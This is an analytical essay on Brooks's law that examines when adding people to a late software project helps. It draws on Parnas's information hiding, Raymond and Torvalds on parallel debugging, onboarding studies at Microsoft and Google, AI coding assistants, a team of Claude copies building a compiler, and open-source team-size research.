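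Better information should help, and Baker's experiment offers some support for this. Graduate students at the Naval Postgraduate School in California managed a simulated software project based on a real one at NASA. Every 40 simulated days they read a status report, set the staffing level and revised their cost estimate. One group saw the project grow gradually to 610 tasks, each about 50 lines of code, by day 100. The other group learned of the whole increase at once, after the report for day 80. Baker concluded that greater visibility, meaning an accurate picture of a project's size and progress, significantly improved the schedule. Her subjects were students playing a game, and she varied what they knew about the size of the job rather than how much of it was done, though a manager needs to know both to work out the remaining time.

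Sometimes a manager can find out how much work remains by waiting. In Brooks's example, the manager doesn't know at the end of month 2 whether three months of work remain or six. If R is 2 person-months and e is 0.8, the break-even time for adding two people is four months. Adding them would delay the project by about a week if three months remain, but save about two weeks if six do.

If the team has reached its second milestone by the end of month 3, two months remain and she should not add people. If it hasn't, about five months probably remain, which is still enough time for new people to help. By waiting, she will have lost about a week of the possible saving, roughly as much as she would have lost by adding people to a project that didn't need them.

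## How the work divides: modules, independent tasks and sequences

Even when months remain, newcomers help only if the work divides into parts they can do without waiting for other people or constantly consulting them.

Suppose a company is building an online shop. The work is modular because one programmer can write the part that takes payments while another writes the part that tracks stock, though neither part is much use until it works with the other. Repairing twenty unrelated programs, each with a known fault, is a set of independent tasks because each repair is useful even if nobody finishes the rest. Moving the shop's customer records to a new database is sequential. Somebody has to design the database, copy the records into it, check them and then switch over, so a newcomer can't start checking records until somebody has copied them.

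Modular work costs more than independent work because the parts have to fit together. Brooks estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* that a program written as part of a larger system costs at least three times as much to develop as a standalone program that does the same job. Its programmers must keep to precisely defined inputs and outputs and test it with the other parts in every combination they expect. Brooks gives no measurements to support the figure.

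Modular work can also end in a sequence. Brooks advised teams to add one component at a time to the system under test, and to repeat the earlier tests after each addition. Suppose a system has six modules, each of which takes one person eight weeks to write. When all six are ready, the team adds them one by one, at a week each. Three people finish in 22 weeks and six people finish in 14. To employ twelve people, the manager splits the system into twelve modules of four weeks each. The writing now takes four weeks, but the testing takes twelve, so the project takes 16 weeks. The team of twelve is two weeks slower than the team of six, although nobody in this example needs training or attends a meeting. (Smaller modules might take less than a week each to test, but there would be more combinations of them.)

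Some of the waiting is avoidable. Brooks recommended writing dummy components, which imitate a missing part well enough for programmers to test the parts that connect to it. This takes effort, and he thought a project might reasonably have half as much temporary testing code and data as product code.

### Hiding decisions inside modules

How much a newcomer has to learn depends on where the module boundaries are. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a program that makes an index. The program takes each line of a text, moves the first word to the end, and repeats this until every word has come first once. It then prints the versions of every line in one alphabetical list.

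Most programmers would make each step a module, with one to read the text, one to rotate the lines, one to sort them and one to print them. These modules all work directly on the tables that hold the text in memory, so every programmer must know how the tables are laid out. In the design Parnas preferred, one module stores the text, and only its programmer needs to know how. Other modules get a character by giving its line, its word and its position in the word. Parnas called this principle information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the rest of the program, preferably a decision that is difficult or likely to change.

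If the text grows too large for the computer's memory, the team has to change every module in the step-by-step design but only the storage module in the information-hiding design. The groups writing the step-by-step version must also design the tables together before they can work separately. With information hiding, they need to agree on little more than the names and inputs of some functions, so they can split up much earlier. Nobody can understand the printing module in the step-by-step design without knowing something about the reading, rotating and sorting. Parnas believed his own design avoided this, though he called that a subjective judgment.

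A newcomer to a late project can therefore start with one module and its interfaces, which shortens her assimilation time and leaves her teacher less to explain. She doesn't need to hear about changes to decisions hidden inside other modules, so the enlarged team also loses less output to communication. In Brooks's example of two people joining a team of three, cutting the assimilation time from a month to half a month raises the repartitioning loss the team can absorb from 3 person-months to 4.5. Newcomers still have to learn the project's goals and plan of work.

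Parnas didn't measure any of these savings. He acknowledged that a good programmer could write the whole index program in a week or two, and he asked readers to treat it as though it were a large project. Students had used his design successfully in a class, but he didn't report whether they finished sooner than students using the other design.

Brooks had run OS/360 on the opposite principle, that every programmer should see everything. Each programmer had a copy of the project workbook, which contained all the specifications and technical memoranda. Within six months the workbook was about five feet thick. An average day brought 150 pages of changes, and filing them took a significant part of the working day until the project switched to microfiche. Even so, Brooks rejected Parnas's proposal in 1975. It required complete and precise definitions of every interface, and he considered relying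 on them "a recipe for disaster".

Brooks (1995) later changed his mind, writing in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong." His reasons were more about design than staffing. Information hiding made programs easier to change and let programmers build from larger pieces. But he warned that either approach could end in disaster, because programmers who can't see inside a neighbouring module may misunderstand what its interface means.

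### The boundaries have to come first

Modules make it easier to add people only if the boundaries between them exist before the people arrive. Parnas treated the boundaries as decisions that a team must make before work on separate modules can begin. If a project already has them, its manager can give a newcomer a module that nobody has started. If it doesn't, somebody has to repartition the work when the project is already late. Only the experienced staff know the system well enough to do that, and they are also the only people who can teach the newcomers.

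In Brooks's example, with a month of training and no repartitioning loss, the enlarged team finishes at month 4.4, about 18 days before the original team would have. If all three experienced people must spend half a month drawing boundaries before the training can start, the project ends at month 4.9, and the two newcomers save only three days. If the new boundaries are good enough to halve the training time, the project ends at month 4.6. If the same boundaries had existed from the start, it would have ended at month 4.1.

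A hurried division is also likely to be poor. Parnas observed that programmers usually begin with a flowchart and turn each step into a module, which he thought was almost always a mistake. A manager who has an afternoon to split up a late project will probably do the same. By then the team has written much of the code around the old boundaries, or around none, and may have to rewrite it before the new division helps.

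### How large a team can the work use?

A formula mentioned earlier, in which people can share only a fraction of the work, also has a term for communication:

t = W[1 − p(n − 1)/n + c × n(n − 1)/2]

Here t is the time to completion, W is the time one person would need, n is the number of people and p is the share of the work that they can divide. The time that communication adds for each pair of people is c, as a fraction of W. The table gives the best team size for a few invented values.

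| Divisible share, p | Cost per pair, c | Best team size | Time needed, as a share of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 8 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.0002 | 17 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 6 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 14 | 55% |

The sequential share sets a minimum time for the job, however well people communicate. If p is 0.9, the job takes at least a tenth of W, and if p is 0.5, it takes at least half. Better communication does increase the best team size, but cutting the time each pair spends communicating to a tenth only about doubles it, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the team.

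Better module boundaries can still determine whether a larger team is faster. With p at 0.9 and c at 0.002, a team of twelve takes about 14 percent longer than a team of eight. If c is 0.0002 instead, the team of twelve takes about 14 percent less time.

The formula ignores training, so it can show that a team is below its best size but not that adding people late would save time overall. It also adds the time each pair spends communicating to the project's length, as if all work stopped whenever two people talked. If everyone else keeps working meanwhile, the communication time is divided across the team, and the best size for p = 0.9 and c = 0.002 is 30 instead of 8. A manager shouldn't choose a team size from either figure, but under both assumptions the best size rises as each pair needs less time to communicate.

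### Can many people debug at once?

The value of p depends heavily on debugging, because testing takes up half the schedule under Brooks's rule of thumb. Brooks believed that debugging was sequential by nature. The best-known argument against him comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who studied the development of the free operating system Linux. Linus Torvalds began releasing its core, or kernel, in 1991. Hundreds of volunteers tested the kernel and sent in corrections, and in the early days Torvalds sometimes released more than one new version a day.

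In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (2002) sums up his view in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often* with the phrase "Debugging is parallelizable". People looking for faults have to communicate with a coordinating developer, but hardly need to talk to each other. In a later section, he describes typical open-source projects as a core of one to three developers surrounded by a "halo" of testers and occasional contributors. Only the core bears the full burden of communication between pairs. He accuses Brooks of assuming that everyone on a project talks to everyone else, which is a little unfair, since Brooks made his count of pairs conditional on that.

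Raymond also explained why having more developers helps with the hardest faults. One fault can produce several symptoms, and a developer may see several trails from a symptom to its cause without knowing which is easiest. Suppose there are five trails, one that takes a day to follow and four that take ten days each. A developer who picks one at random and follows it to the end needs 8.2 days on average. If five developers each take a different trail, one of them finds the fault in a day and the other four can stop. This is faster and also takes less work in total, five developer-days instead of an average of 8.2, though a single developer who knew when to give up on a trail would do better than 8.2 days.

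Torvalds's distinction between finding a problem and understanding it settles much of the dispute. Raymond had first claimed that, with enough people looking, every problem would be obvious to somebody. Torvalds replied that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is harder. Many people can search at once because one person's failure to find a fault doesn't hold up anyone else. Deciding how to repair a fault takes more coordination, because two repairs may conflict and a repair to one part can break another. Somebody has to choose between conflicting repairs and test the result in the whole system.

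Brooks and Raymond largely agree on this second part of the work. Brooks wanted one person to authorize every change to a system under test. On OS/360, programmers needed the integration manager's permission to change a component once they had handed it over for integration. In Raymond's account of Linux, all reports and corrections pass through the core developers. Adding people therefore speeds up debugging as long as finding faults is the slow part, but no longer does once the people who approve repairs are fully occupied.

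Raymond's evidence about the search for faults is weaker than his explanation of it. He inferred from one successful project, reasoning that a system as complex as Linux would have collapsed under its undiscovered faults if he were wrong. University lecture notes also titled *The Cathedral and The Bazaar* comment that relying on many readers to notice every security flaw hasn't always worked. Raymond conceded that extra testers may not make the deepest fault any simpler, though they make it more likely that somebody has the right tools for it.

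### Dividing what looked like one task

Whether debugging is sequential can also depend on how a team tests. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes a project from early 2026 in which 16 copies of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote a compiler without human supervision. A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can carry out. At first the compiler failed many tests, and each copy chose a different failure to fix. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of the tests, each copy worked on getting it to translate a different small program.

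Then the copies tried to translate the Linux kernel, and 16 were no better than one. The kernel either worked or didn't, so every copy ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' repairs. Carlini got around this by writing a test that translated most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new one. If the kernel still worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it failed, the test could switch more files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Each copy could then look for different faults in different files.

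Carlini's solution turned one sequence into many separate searches, without any change to the kernel or the compiler's modules. But it depended on having another compiler that already gave correct results, and few new systems have such a reference to be checked against. An experienced person also had to think of the solution, and Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the working environment. Some remaining faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, so checking each file separately would have missed them. Near the end, new features often broke old ones.

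### When the interface is wrong

Clean boundaries between modules are little help if the people on either side misunderstand what they agreed. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks describes a programmer who makes a function slower because statistics suggest that other programs will seldom use it. Meanwhile, a colleague designs a major part of the system that depends on the function being fast. Each module may pass its own tests, and the conflict may not appear until somebody puts the two together.

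Adding people can make a faulty interface harder to fix, because more programmers write code that relies on it and has to be changed once the fault is discovered. Newcomers who know only their own module are also the least likely to notice the fault. Even Parnas got an interface wrong in his small index program. He specified the order of the rotated lines, and later realized that this needlessly ruled out some simpler ways of building the program.

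Brooks's remedy was to have an outside group check the specification before anyone wrote code. He quotes Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories as saying that developers won't admit when they don't understand a specification and will invent something to fill the gaps. A newcomer's ignorance is useful for this job because she has to ask about everything the specification leaves out. The check does far more good at the beginning of a project than near the end, when correcting the specification means rewriting finished modules.

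### A hundred reports and one reader

Searching for faults is not a set of independent tasks if one person must read all the reports. Suppose a maintainer can deal with ten reports a day, and ten searchers each send one a day. Ten more searchers would add a hundred unread reports every two working weeks without speeding up repairs. If half the reports now repeat earlier ones and the maintainer reads them in order, he deals with only five new faults a day. The extra searchers therefore slow repairs, unless they find more serious faults and he can quickly pick those out.

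Linux had a similar problem in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, reports to the kernel's private security mailing list rose from two or three a week two years earlier to five to ten a day by March. Most described real faults, but many were duplicates, because people were running the same AI tools on the same code and couldn't see what others had already sent. In May, Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes his complaint that people spent all their time forwarding reports or replying that the fault had been fixed weeks before.

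Raymond had written that duplicated work was almost never a problem in the Linux world, because everyone quickly learned from frequent releases what others had fixed, and because testers approached the program with different tools and habits. Neither reason applied to people who used the same tools and reported to a private list, and having many searchers is much less useful if they all look in the same places.

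The kernel's developers responded with new documentation in which they tell people to send faults found with AI directly and publicly to whoever maintains the affected part, along with a tested way to reproduce them. This spreads the reading among more people and lets searchers see what others have found. Torvalds also asked searchers to send a repair with each report, which shifts more of the work to them, but a maintainer still has to judge whether each repair is safe. A project with a long queue of reports therefore gains more from another person who can make that judgment than from another searcher.

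### The critical path

A project's critical path is its longest chain of steps that must each wait for the one before. A delay to any step on it delays the whole project, while other steps can slip a little without affecting the finish. Brooks recommended charting which steps depend on which, mainly because drawing the chart forces people to plan in detail early. The chart also shows where an extra person could save time.

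Suppose an expert needs ten weeks to repair the core of a system. Meanwhile, four colleagues need six weeks for everything else. The final test of both parts takes two weeks, so the project lasts 12 weeks. Two newcomers join the four colleagues and reduce their part from six weeks to four. Their work can be divided easily and the newcomers do it well, but the project still takes 12 weeks because everyone has to wait for the expert. If the expert spends a week teaching the newcomers, the project takes 13 weeks.

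The newcomers would help more by taking over some of the expert's other work. If she spends one day a week on meetings, records and routine questions, her ten weeks contain only eight weeks of repairs. If newcomers took over those duties, and needed none of her time to learn them, the work would finish in ten weeks instead of 12 without their working on the core. Brooks described a similar arrangement, the surgical team, which he credited to Harlan Mills. One chief programmer designs and writes the program, while others edit the documentation, keep the records and handle the administration.

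This way of helping also has a limit. Even after the newcomers take over all the expert's other duties, her eight weeks of repairs are still the longest part of the project before the final test. Adding people elsewhere would shorten the project only if she could finish in less than six weeks, because everyone would then be waiting for her four colleagues instead of her.

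## Who is added: newcomers who already know the work

Most newcomers need some teaching, unlike the helpers who took over the expert's meetings and records. *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects* (Sim and Holt, 1998) compares joining a software team to moving to a new country, where an immigrant has to learn the job, the local customs and sometimes a new language. How long this takes depends on what the newcomer already knew, and "experienced" can mean several things.

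A newcomer may already know the field, such as banking; the tools, such as the programming language; the system being built, including why its parts are the way they are; or the people, and so whom to ask about what. A programmer hired from a rival bank probably knows the field and the tools very well, but nothing about the system or the team.

These kinds of knowledge affect the break-even condition differently. A newcomer who already knows the programming language has a shorter assimilation time, a, but saves her colleagues little teaching, because she could have learned the language from a book. The mentoring load, m, may rise, since her remaining questions are all ones only colleagues can answer. Knowledge of the field has a similar effect but saves more teaching, because colleagues would have had to explain some of it. Knowledge of the system both shortens assimilation and saves teaching.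 Knowing the people mainly lowers the mentoring load, because she can take each question straight to the person who can answer it.

The table uses invented values to show the effect in Brooks's example, in which two people join a team of three with three months of work left.

| What both newcomers already know | Assimilation time, a | Mentoring load, m | Repartitioning loss at which they stop helping |
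|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 1 month | 0.5 | 3 person-months |
| The people | 1 month | 0.25 | 3.5 person-months |
| The tools | 0.5 month | 1 | 4 person-months |
| The system | 0.5 month | 0.5 | 4.5 person-months |
| Everything | None | None | 6 person-months |

Shortening the time a newcomer spends learning the work helps more than reducing the time others spend teaching her, because she isn't yet producing while she learns, even if she learns on her own. Someone who already knows the system can also help divide the work again.

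### Berkun's exceptions

Scott Berkun, in *The exceptions to Brooks' Law* (2006), objected that the law treats all added people as equal. He would consider adding a good programmer who knows the code and is friends with half the team, especially if she had joined projects late before. He thought some people are better at doing complicated work in unfamiliar settings without disturbing others, and that this has little to do with programming talent. The Shape of Code blogger also mentions an ability to pick things up quickly, which he considers important but nebulous. A manager can look up who has worked on the code, but has little besides reputation for judging this ability.

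Berkun's other five exceptions are more about the team and its manager:

- Some teams are better than others at teaching and at absorbing change.
- A late finish may be acceptable if the product is better.
- Newcomers settle in more easily if the manager explains why they are coming, gives them clear roles and finds them a willing mentor.
- Experienced newcomers can help if the project is late because the team lacks their skills or works badly.
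- A manager can combine adding people with other measures, such as cutting features or removing a disruptive programmer.

The point about quality isn't an exception here, because the project still finishes later. Cutting features makes the project finish sooner whether or not anybody joins, so it isn't evidence that newcomers help.

The break-even formula has no term for the exception about missing skills. Suppose someone with a missing skill joins a team of ten and, once she has settled in, each of the ten gets 5 percent more done. She has added half a person's output on top of her own. But Berkun warned that many projects are late for reasons that have nothing to do with the programmers, such as dysfunctional executives, and no new programmer can fix those.

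Berkun based the exceptions on what he had seen, without data, and a manager who wants to hire can nearly always find one that seems to fit. One of his readers, Ben Bryant, complained of "death by a thousand caveats" and thought such lists let managers argue themselves out of any truth. Berkun's point about who joins is harder to misuse this way, because anyone can check whether a candidate has worked on the code before.

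Stutzke, who modelled late additions, said that people who join late should be team players who work within the existing process and don't try to change or improve it. Brooks thought this comment especially noteworthy and repeated it in *The Mythical Man-Month*. Stutzke's advice seems to conflict with Berkun's.

Even a better process takes time to learn. If everybody needs a week to learn it and twelve weeks of work remain, the new process must raise the team's output by 9 percent for the rest of the project to make up for that week. If only four weeks remain, it must raise output by a third. Berkun and Stutzke can both be right if the manager, not the newcomer, decides that the process made the project late, and decides it early enough.

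### Does experience elsewhere help?

Data from Microsoft suggest that Berkun was right to care about knowledge of the code as well as talent. In *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues studied records of code changes in eight of the company's product groups. They considered new hires up to speed once their output matched the median existing employee's, measured by changes submitted, lines of code changed and files changed. They also surveyed developers who had joined 6 to 13 months earlier and received 411 complete replies.

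Senior hires did not catch up first, which suggests that general experience does not shorten assimilation much. The median developer with more than three years' experience took about 20 percent longer to submit a first change than the median new hire without industry experience. Senior hires then took about 6 percent longer to match their colleagues in lines changed and 22 percent longer in files changed. Experience made almost no difference to how long new hires took to match their colleagues in number of changes.

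These figures may understate the value of experience. Managers probably give senior hires harder problems, and a count of changed lines doesn't include a good design discussion. But the simplest explanation is that senior hires knew the field and some of the tools but still had to learn Microsoft's systems and ways of working. In the survey, most groups reported that prior knowledge of languages, tools and processes helped people get up to speed. Opinions were mixed on whether knowing the team beforehand helped.

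In these records, assimilation time also depended on the task. New hires took roughly twice as long to match their colleagues in the number of files changed as in the number of changes, presumably because a change that affects many files requires a broader understanding. A manager can therefore expect help sooner with small, self-contained repairs than with changes across the whole system. New hires also reported that getting access and permissions held up their first change, a delay unrelated to how much they knew.

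Microsoft kept the actual durations confidential. A second paper by Rastogi and colleagues (2017) says only that new hires often take several weeks to become as productive as existing employees. DX's *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*, a newsletter article, reports that new engineers at Google took three to six weeks longer to get up to speed after onboarding went remote at the start of the pandemic. That increase alone is comparable to the month Brooks allowed for training, though the pandemic also disrupted work in other ways. Google also found its measures too erratic to use for individuals, so a manager can't expect to predict how long a particular person will need.

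None of this shows whether McConnell was right about the month of training in Brooks's example, because newcomers have much less to learn on a small, new project than in a product group at Microsoft or Google.

Smaller studies are better at describing what newcomers learn than at measuring how long it takes. Sim and Holt interviewed four recent hires and found seven patterns in the way they settled in. Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues studied 18 newcomers on 18 projects in *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*, and described each project as a landscape whose features a newcomer has to learn. Because there was only about one newcomer per project, the study couldn't separate the effect of a newcomer's learning speed from that of the project's difficulty.

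### Learning in pairs

A manager who can't find anyone who knows the work may still be able to help newcomers learn it faster. Williams, Shukla and Antón (2004), in *An Initial Exploration of the Relationship Between Pair Programming and Brooks' Law*, started from anecdotes that teams that program in pairs benefit from newcomers sooner than teams whose newcomers work alone. Their simulation supported the anecdotes, but its values came from a small survey of people who were easy to reach, and they described their findings as initial.

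The idea is plausible, because a newcomer who sits with an experienced colleague learns while they do real work together. If the pair produces three-quarters of what the colleague would have produced alone, the mentoring load is effectively 0.25, even though the colleague spends all day with the newcomer. Most teams that pair also change partners regularly, as Shukla noted in her thesis, so the newcomer meets more of the team and nobody has to do all the teaching.

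New hires at Microsoft also said that pair programming and talking with the team were the most effective ways to get up to speed. The colleagues who helped most, they said, were those who had recently gotten up to speed themselves. If they are right, a recent hire may be a better teacher than the person whose work everyone is waiting for, and having the recent hire teach delays a late project less.

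*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) summarizes Dybå and colleagues' review of 15 pair programming studies. Pairs finished tasks faster and did better work, but used more person-hours, and the benefit was smaller for more expert programmers and more complex tasks. Pairing may therefore help less when the newcomer is already an expert or the remaining tasks are hard.

### Can AI assistants do the teaching?

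AI coding assistants can explain unfamiliar code and answer questions that would otherwise interrupt a colleague. This might reduce both the time newcomers take to learn the work and the time colleagues spend mentoring them, but the evidence is still weak.

In the *Echoes of AI* (2025) experiment, developers who used AI assistants had a 30.7 percent shorter median time on their first task than those who didn't. Many participants found the Java tools unfamiliar and hard to set up, and their comments suggested that the assistants made it easier to get started. If assimilation time in Brooks's example fell by the same proportion, the team could absorb a repartitioning loss of about 3.9 person-months instead of 3. But finishing one task isn't the same as learning a project, and the assistants may have saved time simply by writing code.

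The same study raises the possibility that assistants will make programs much larger. It also suggests that participants who took over larger programs may have needed longer to find their way around. An assistant could therefore help a newcomer now but slow down people who join later.

Studies of general productivity are only indirect evidence about newcomers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes a trial by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, whose output rose by 26 percent on average with an AI assistant. Junior developers accounted for most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, AI tools made experienced open-source maintainers 19 percent slower on their own projects, although they believed they had been faster. These results are only weakly encouraging for newcomers, because a junior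 developer may have worked on the same system for two years. Neither study measured how long anyone took to learn a system, and both used assistants that are now more than a year old.

*LACY* (2026), which proposes guided tours of code for newcomers, suggests that AI helps people who already know the code more than people who don't. It cites a study in which experienced contributors who used AI tools gave expert-level insights 70 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for less experienced participants. Both groups used AI, so these figures don't show which group gained more from it. The gap might have been wider without the tools.

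*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed developers who used AI assistants. Most said the assistants made them more productive, partly by helping them understand code and try new languages, though 13 of 57 reported little or no gain. Becker's study of maintainers is a reason not to rely on such self-reports.

An assistant can probably teach a newcomer a language or a tool fairly well, but colleagues wouldn't have spent much time teaching her that anyway. It can also explain what a piece of code does, but it is less likely to know why the team wrote it that way if nobody recorded the reasons.

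### What a newcomer does to the group

Gren (2019) argues in *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law* that a newcomer may set the team back even if she knows the field, the tools and the code perfectly. He relies on the psychologist Susan Wheelan's model, in which groups develop in four stages. In the first, people are cautious and depend on their leader. In the second, they argue about roles and goals. If the arguments go well, they reach a third stage, where they trust each other and divide the work by skill. They get the most done in the fourth. Gren argues that when someone joins, the group falls back and has to settle its roles and norms again. The newcomer can't learn these norms from a document because they are mostly unspoken.

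Unlike teaching, this setback affects everybody. If a team of eight loses a tenth of its output for two months, it loses 1.6 person-months, which is most of what one fully productive newcomer would add in that time. The loss belongs on the right side of the break-even condition, next to the repartitioning loss. If the loss doesn't grow much with the number of newcomers, adding a single person to a team that works well gains little.

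Gren uses this explanation to answer Berkun. A programmer who is friends with half the team settles in faster, so he thinks she supports his explanation and is not an exception to the law. He is wary of removing a disruptive programmer because a group's troubles seldom come from one person and groups tend to look for scapegoats. He concludes that Brooks's law would hold even for an ideal team whose members all knew everything about the project and could swap roles without any loss.

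That goes too far, because a setback delays the project only if the newcomers can't make up for it in the remaining time. Gren himself says adding a friend of the team might be worth it if enough time is left.

His paper contains no data. He cites earlier research for the claim that groups fall back when members join, and leaves measuring this on late software projects to future studies. He also reports that groups scoring high on a questionnaire for Wheelan's last stage finish projects faster, but this doesn't show how far one newcomer sets a group back, or for how long.

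Brooks had seen something similar but more extreme. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, he recalls about half a dozen attempts to move a project from one laboratory to another. Every time, the new team in effect started again, despite good documentation, some well-advanced designs and some people from the old team. He blamed the breakup of the old team. But a move replaces most of a team at once, which is much more disruptive than adding two people.

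Long projects also have to cope with newcomers all the time. Brooks quotes F. J. Corbató of MIT as saying that a long project must expect 20 percent turnover each year, or two people on a team of ten. If a team lost months of its best work to every newcomer, few teams on long projects would ever work well.

### A former colleague and a famous stranger

Suppose two people offer to help a project that has 12 weeks until its deadline. One left the team a year ago, and the other is an expert who has never seen the system. The former colleague needs a week to catch up, while the expert needs six. Each takes half of an experienced person's time while learning, and repartitioning the work takes one person-week for each of them. Once the expert has caught up, she gets twice as much done as anyone else.

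By the deadline, the former colleague adds 9.5 person-weeks of work and the expert adds 8. The expert is the better choice only if more than 13.5 weeks remain. If just six weeks remain, the former colleague adds 3.5 person-weeks, while the expert reduces the team's output by 4.

A week may be too little for someone to catch up after a year away. Rastogi and colleagues counted people who came back to Microsoft after at least a year as new hires, reasoning that its technology and practices change quickly. This was an assumption, since their results don't separate returning employees from other new hires. If the former colleague needs more than two weeks to catch up, the expert adds more by the 12-week deadline. The manager can roughly estimate how long the former colleague will need by checking how much of the code she knew is still in use and how many of her old colleagues are still there.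 She may also make mistakes that a stranger wouldn't, because she won't ask about a module she thinks she knows, even if someone rewrote it while she was away.

The estimate for the expert is just as uncertain. If she is no more productive than her colleagues, she adds only 2 person-weeks by the deadline. Her fame may also cause trouble. According to Gren, new groups tend to assign roles by superficial status because people don't yet know what the others can do. The team may therefore give her the hardest part of the system before she understands it, or let her change the process against Stutzke's advice.

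The manager could instead keep the expert outside the team and ask her a question she can answer from her knowledge of the field, such as whether an encryption method is sound. She would need perhaps an hour's briefing rather than six weeks of learning, and nobody would have to divide the work again. If the whole project is held up until she answers, she could save more time in an afternoon than she would by joining the team.

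## What records of real projects show

A direct test of Brooks's law would compare late projects that added people with similar late projects that didn't. Both groups would need to have about the same amount of work left when the extra people joined, and to deliver equally good products. Ideally, researchers would choose at random which projects got extra people, because managers tend to send help to the projects in the most trouble.

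Suppose 50 late projects each have three months of work left and another 50 have nine. Managers add people only to the second group, which saves each of those projects two months. They finish after seven months and the others after three. A researcher who compared the averages would conclude that adding people more than doubles the remaining time, although it helped in every case.

Stutzke's test project had no similar project without added people to compare it with. A study of a growing team at Cisco, the maker of networking equipment, comes somewhat closer to a comparison because it follows one team as people join. But it measures failures instead of delivery dates and has no second team to compare against.

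Most of the other data compare large teams with small ones, which doesn't directly show what happens when people join late. A team that has had twenty members for years no longer loses time to training them all or dividing its work again. Comparing it with a team of ten can help estimate the coordination factor, e, but gives almost no information about assimilation time, mentoring load or repartitioning loss.

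### How far a schedule can shrink

The software engineer Barry Boehm studied 63 projects, mostly in aerospace, for his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Brooks (1995) summarizes the results in *The Mythical Man-Month*. The least expensive schedule for a project, in months, is about 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in person-months. Hardly any project succeeded in less than three-quarters of that time, however many people worked on it.

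For a job of 100 person-months, the cube root is 4.64, so the cheapest schedule is 11.6 months, with an average of eight or nine people. Three-quarters of that schedule is 8.7 months. Dividing the work evenly among 33 people gives about three months, but going by Boehm's data, they would be very lucky to finish in eight. A job ten times as large has a cheapest schedule of 25 months, a little over twice as long, with an average of 40 people.

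For a job of twelve person-months, like the one in Brooks's worked example, the formula gives a cheapest schedule of 5.7 months and a minimum of 4.3. The manager in the example had promised to deliver in four, so if the formula applies to a job that small, her plan could never have worked. The example is invented, and a formula based mainly on aerospace projects may not fit a team of three. But a project can be late because its deadline was impossible, and adding people won't fix that.

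Meyer considers the three-quarters limit partly good news. He argues that a manager can never cut the schedule by more than 25 percent, but can cut it by that much with enough money, the right people and good management. He calls this a theorem, though he acknowledges that it is an empirical result. His evidence is a chart in McConnell's 2006 book on software estimation. The chart combines curves from several published studies and cost models. The curves disagree about how much a given saving costs and how large the saving can be, but none shows more than 25 percent.

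Few projects beat the limit, but that doesn't mean every project can reach it. Some of the curves come from models rather than project records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

A more serious problem with using Meyer's figure against Brooks is that it concerns schedules planned from the beginning. Suppose the manager of the 100-person-month job doubles the team at month 6, about halfway through. Newcomers need two months to assimilate, and during that time each takes up half of an experienced person's time. Even if coordination and repartitioning took no time, the project would end at month 10.3, saving 1.3 months, or 11 percent of the schedule. The saving is small because the newcomers missed the first half of the project and slowed the work for two months after they joined.

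The limit restricts how much adding people late can speed up a project. A project that could hardly have finished before month 8.7 with all the people it wanted from the first day won't finish before then with people who arrive in month 6.

But the 25 percent is measured from the cheapest schedule, not from the date when the existing team would finish. Four people would need 25 months for the same 100 person-months of work. Adding people early could cut that time by far more than a quarter without approaching the limit. Late projects are often in this position, because a manager who underestimates the work usually assigns too few people to it.

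### Does each person produce more in a larger team, or less?

Open-source projects give researchers much more data, because their public records show who made each change, called a commit, and when. Two groups, both with members at ETH Zurich, used such records to study how output depends on team size and reached opposite conclusions.

*How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that output grew faster than the number of active developers. In a typical project, twice as many developers produced about 2.5 times as much. By contrast, Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) found that output per person fell as teams grew, which they called the Ringelmann effect.

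Maillart and Sornette (2019) were defending their own work when they compared the two studies' methods in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, but their comparison shows how differently the two groups approached the question.

| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, most with fewer than 50 developers | 58, all with more than 50 developers |
| Who counts as the team | Developers active in the same five days | Everyone active in the past 295 days |
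| Period for measuring output | 5 days | 7 days |
| Measure of output | Number of commits | Number of characters changed |
| Total output when the team doubles | About 2.5 times as much | About 1.1 times as much |

The way a study defines a team can produce both results even when nobody joins or leaves. Suppose five members of a project make four commits each in a quiet week, or 20 in all, and ten members make five each in the week before a release, or 50 in all. If the study counts only the people active each week as the team, doubling the team appears to have multiplied output by 2.5. But the membership hasn't changed, and people worked harder because a release was due.

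The longer window has the opposite bias. Suppose ten regular developers make 100 commits a week, and ten visitors each correct one spelling mistake and never return. For the next 295 days the team is counted as having twenty members, so measured output per person is half what it was, although none of the regulars has slowed down. In the data of Scholtes and colleagues, doubling the team reduced commits per member by about 41 percent, but commits per person active that week by only about 15 percent.

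Scholtes and colleagues also objected to using commits to measure output. Every active developer makes at least one, so they thought the total had to grow at least in proportion to the team. Maillart and Sornette answered with a counterexample. If the busiest developer makes ten commits, the second about seven, the third about six, and so on down to two for the twenty-fifth, then the busiest five make 32 commits and all 25 make 86, so five times as many people make only 2.7 times as many commits. The reply works for teams of this size, but it would fail in a team so large that most members made only one commit, because each extra member would then add exactly one.

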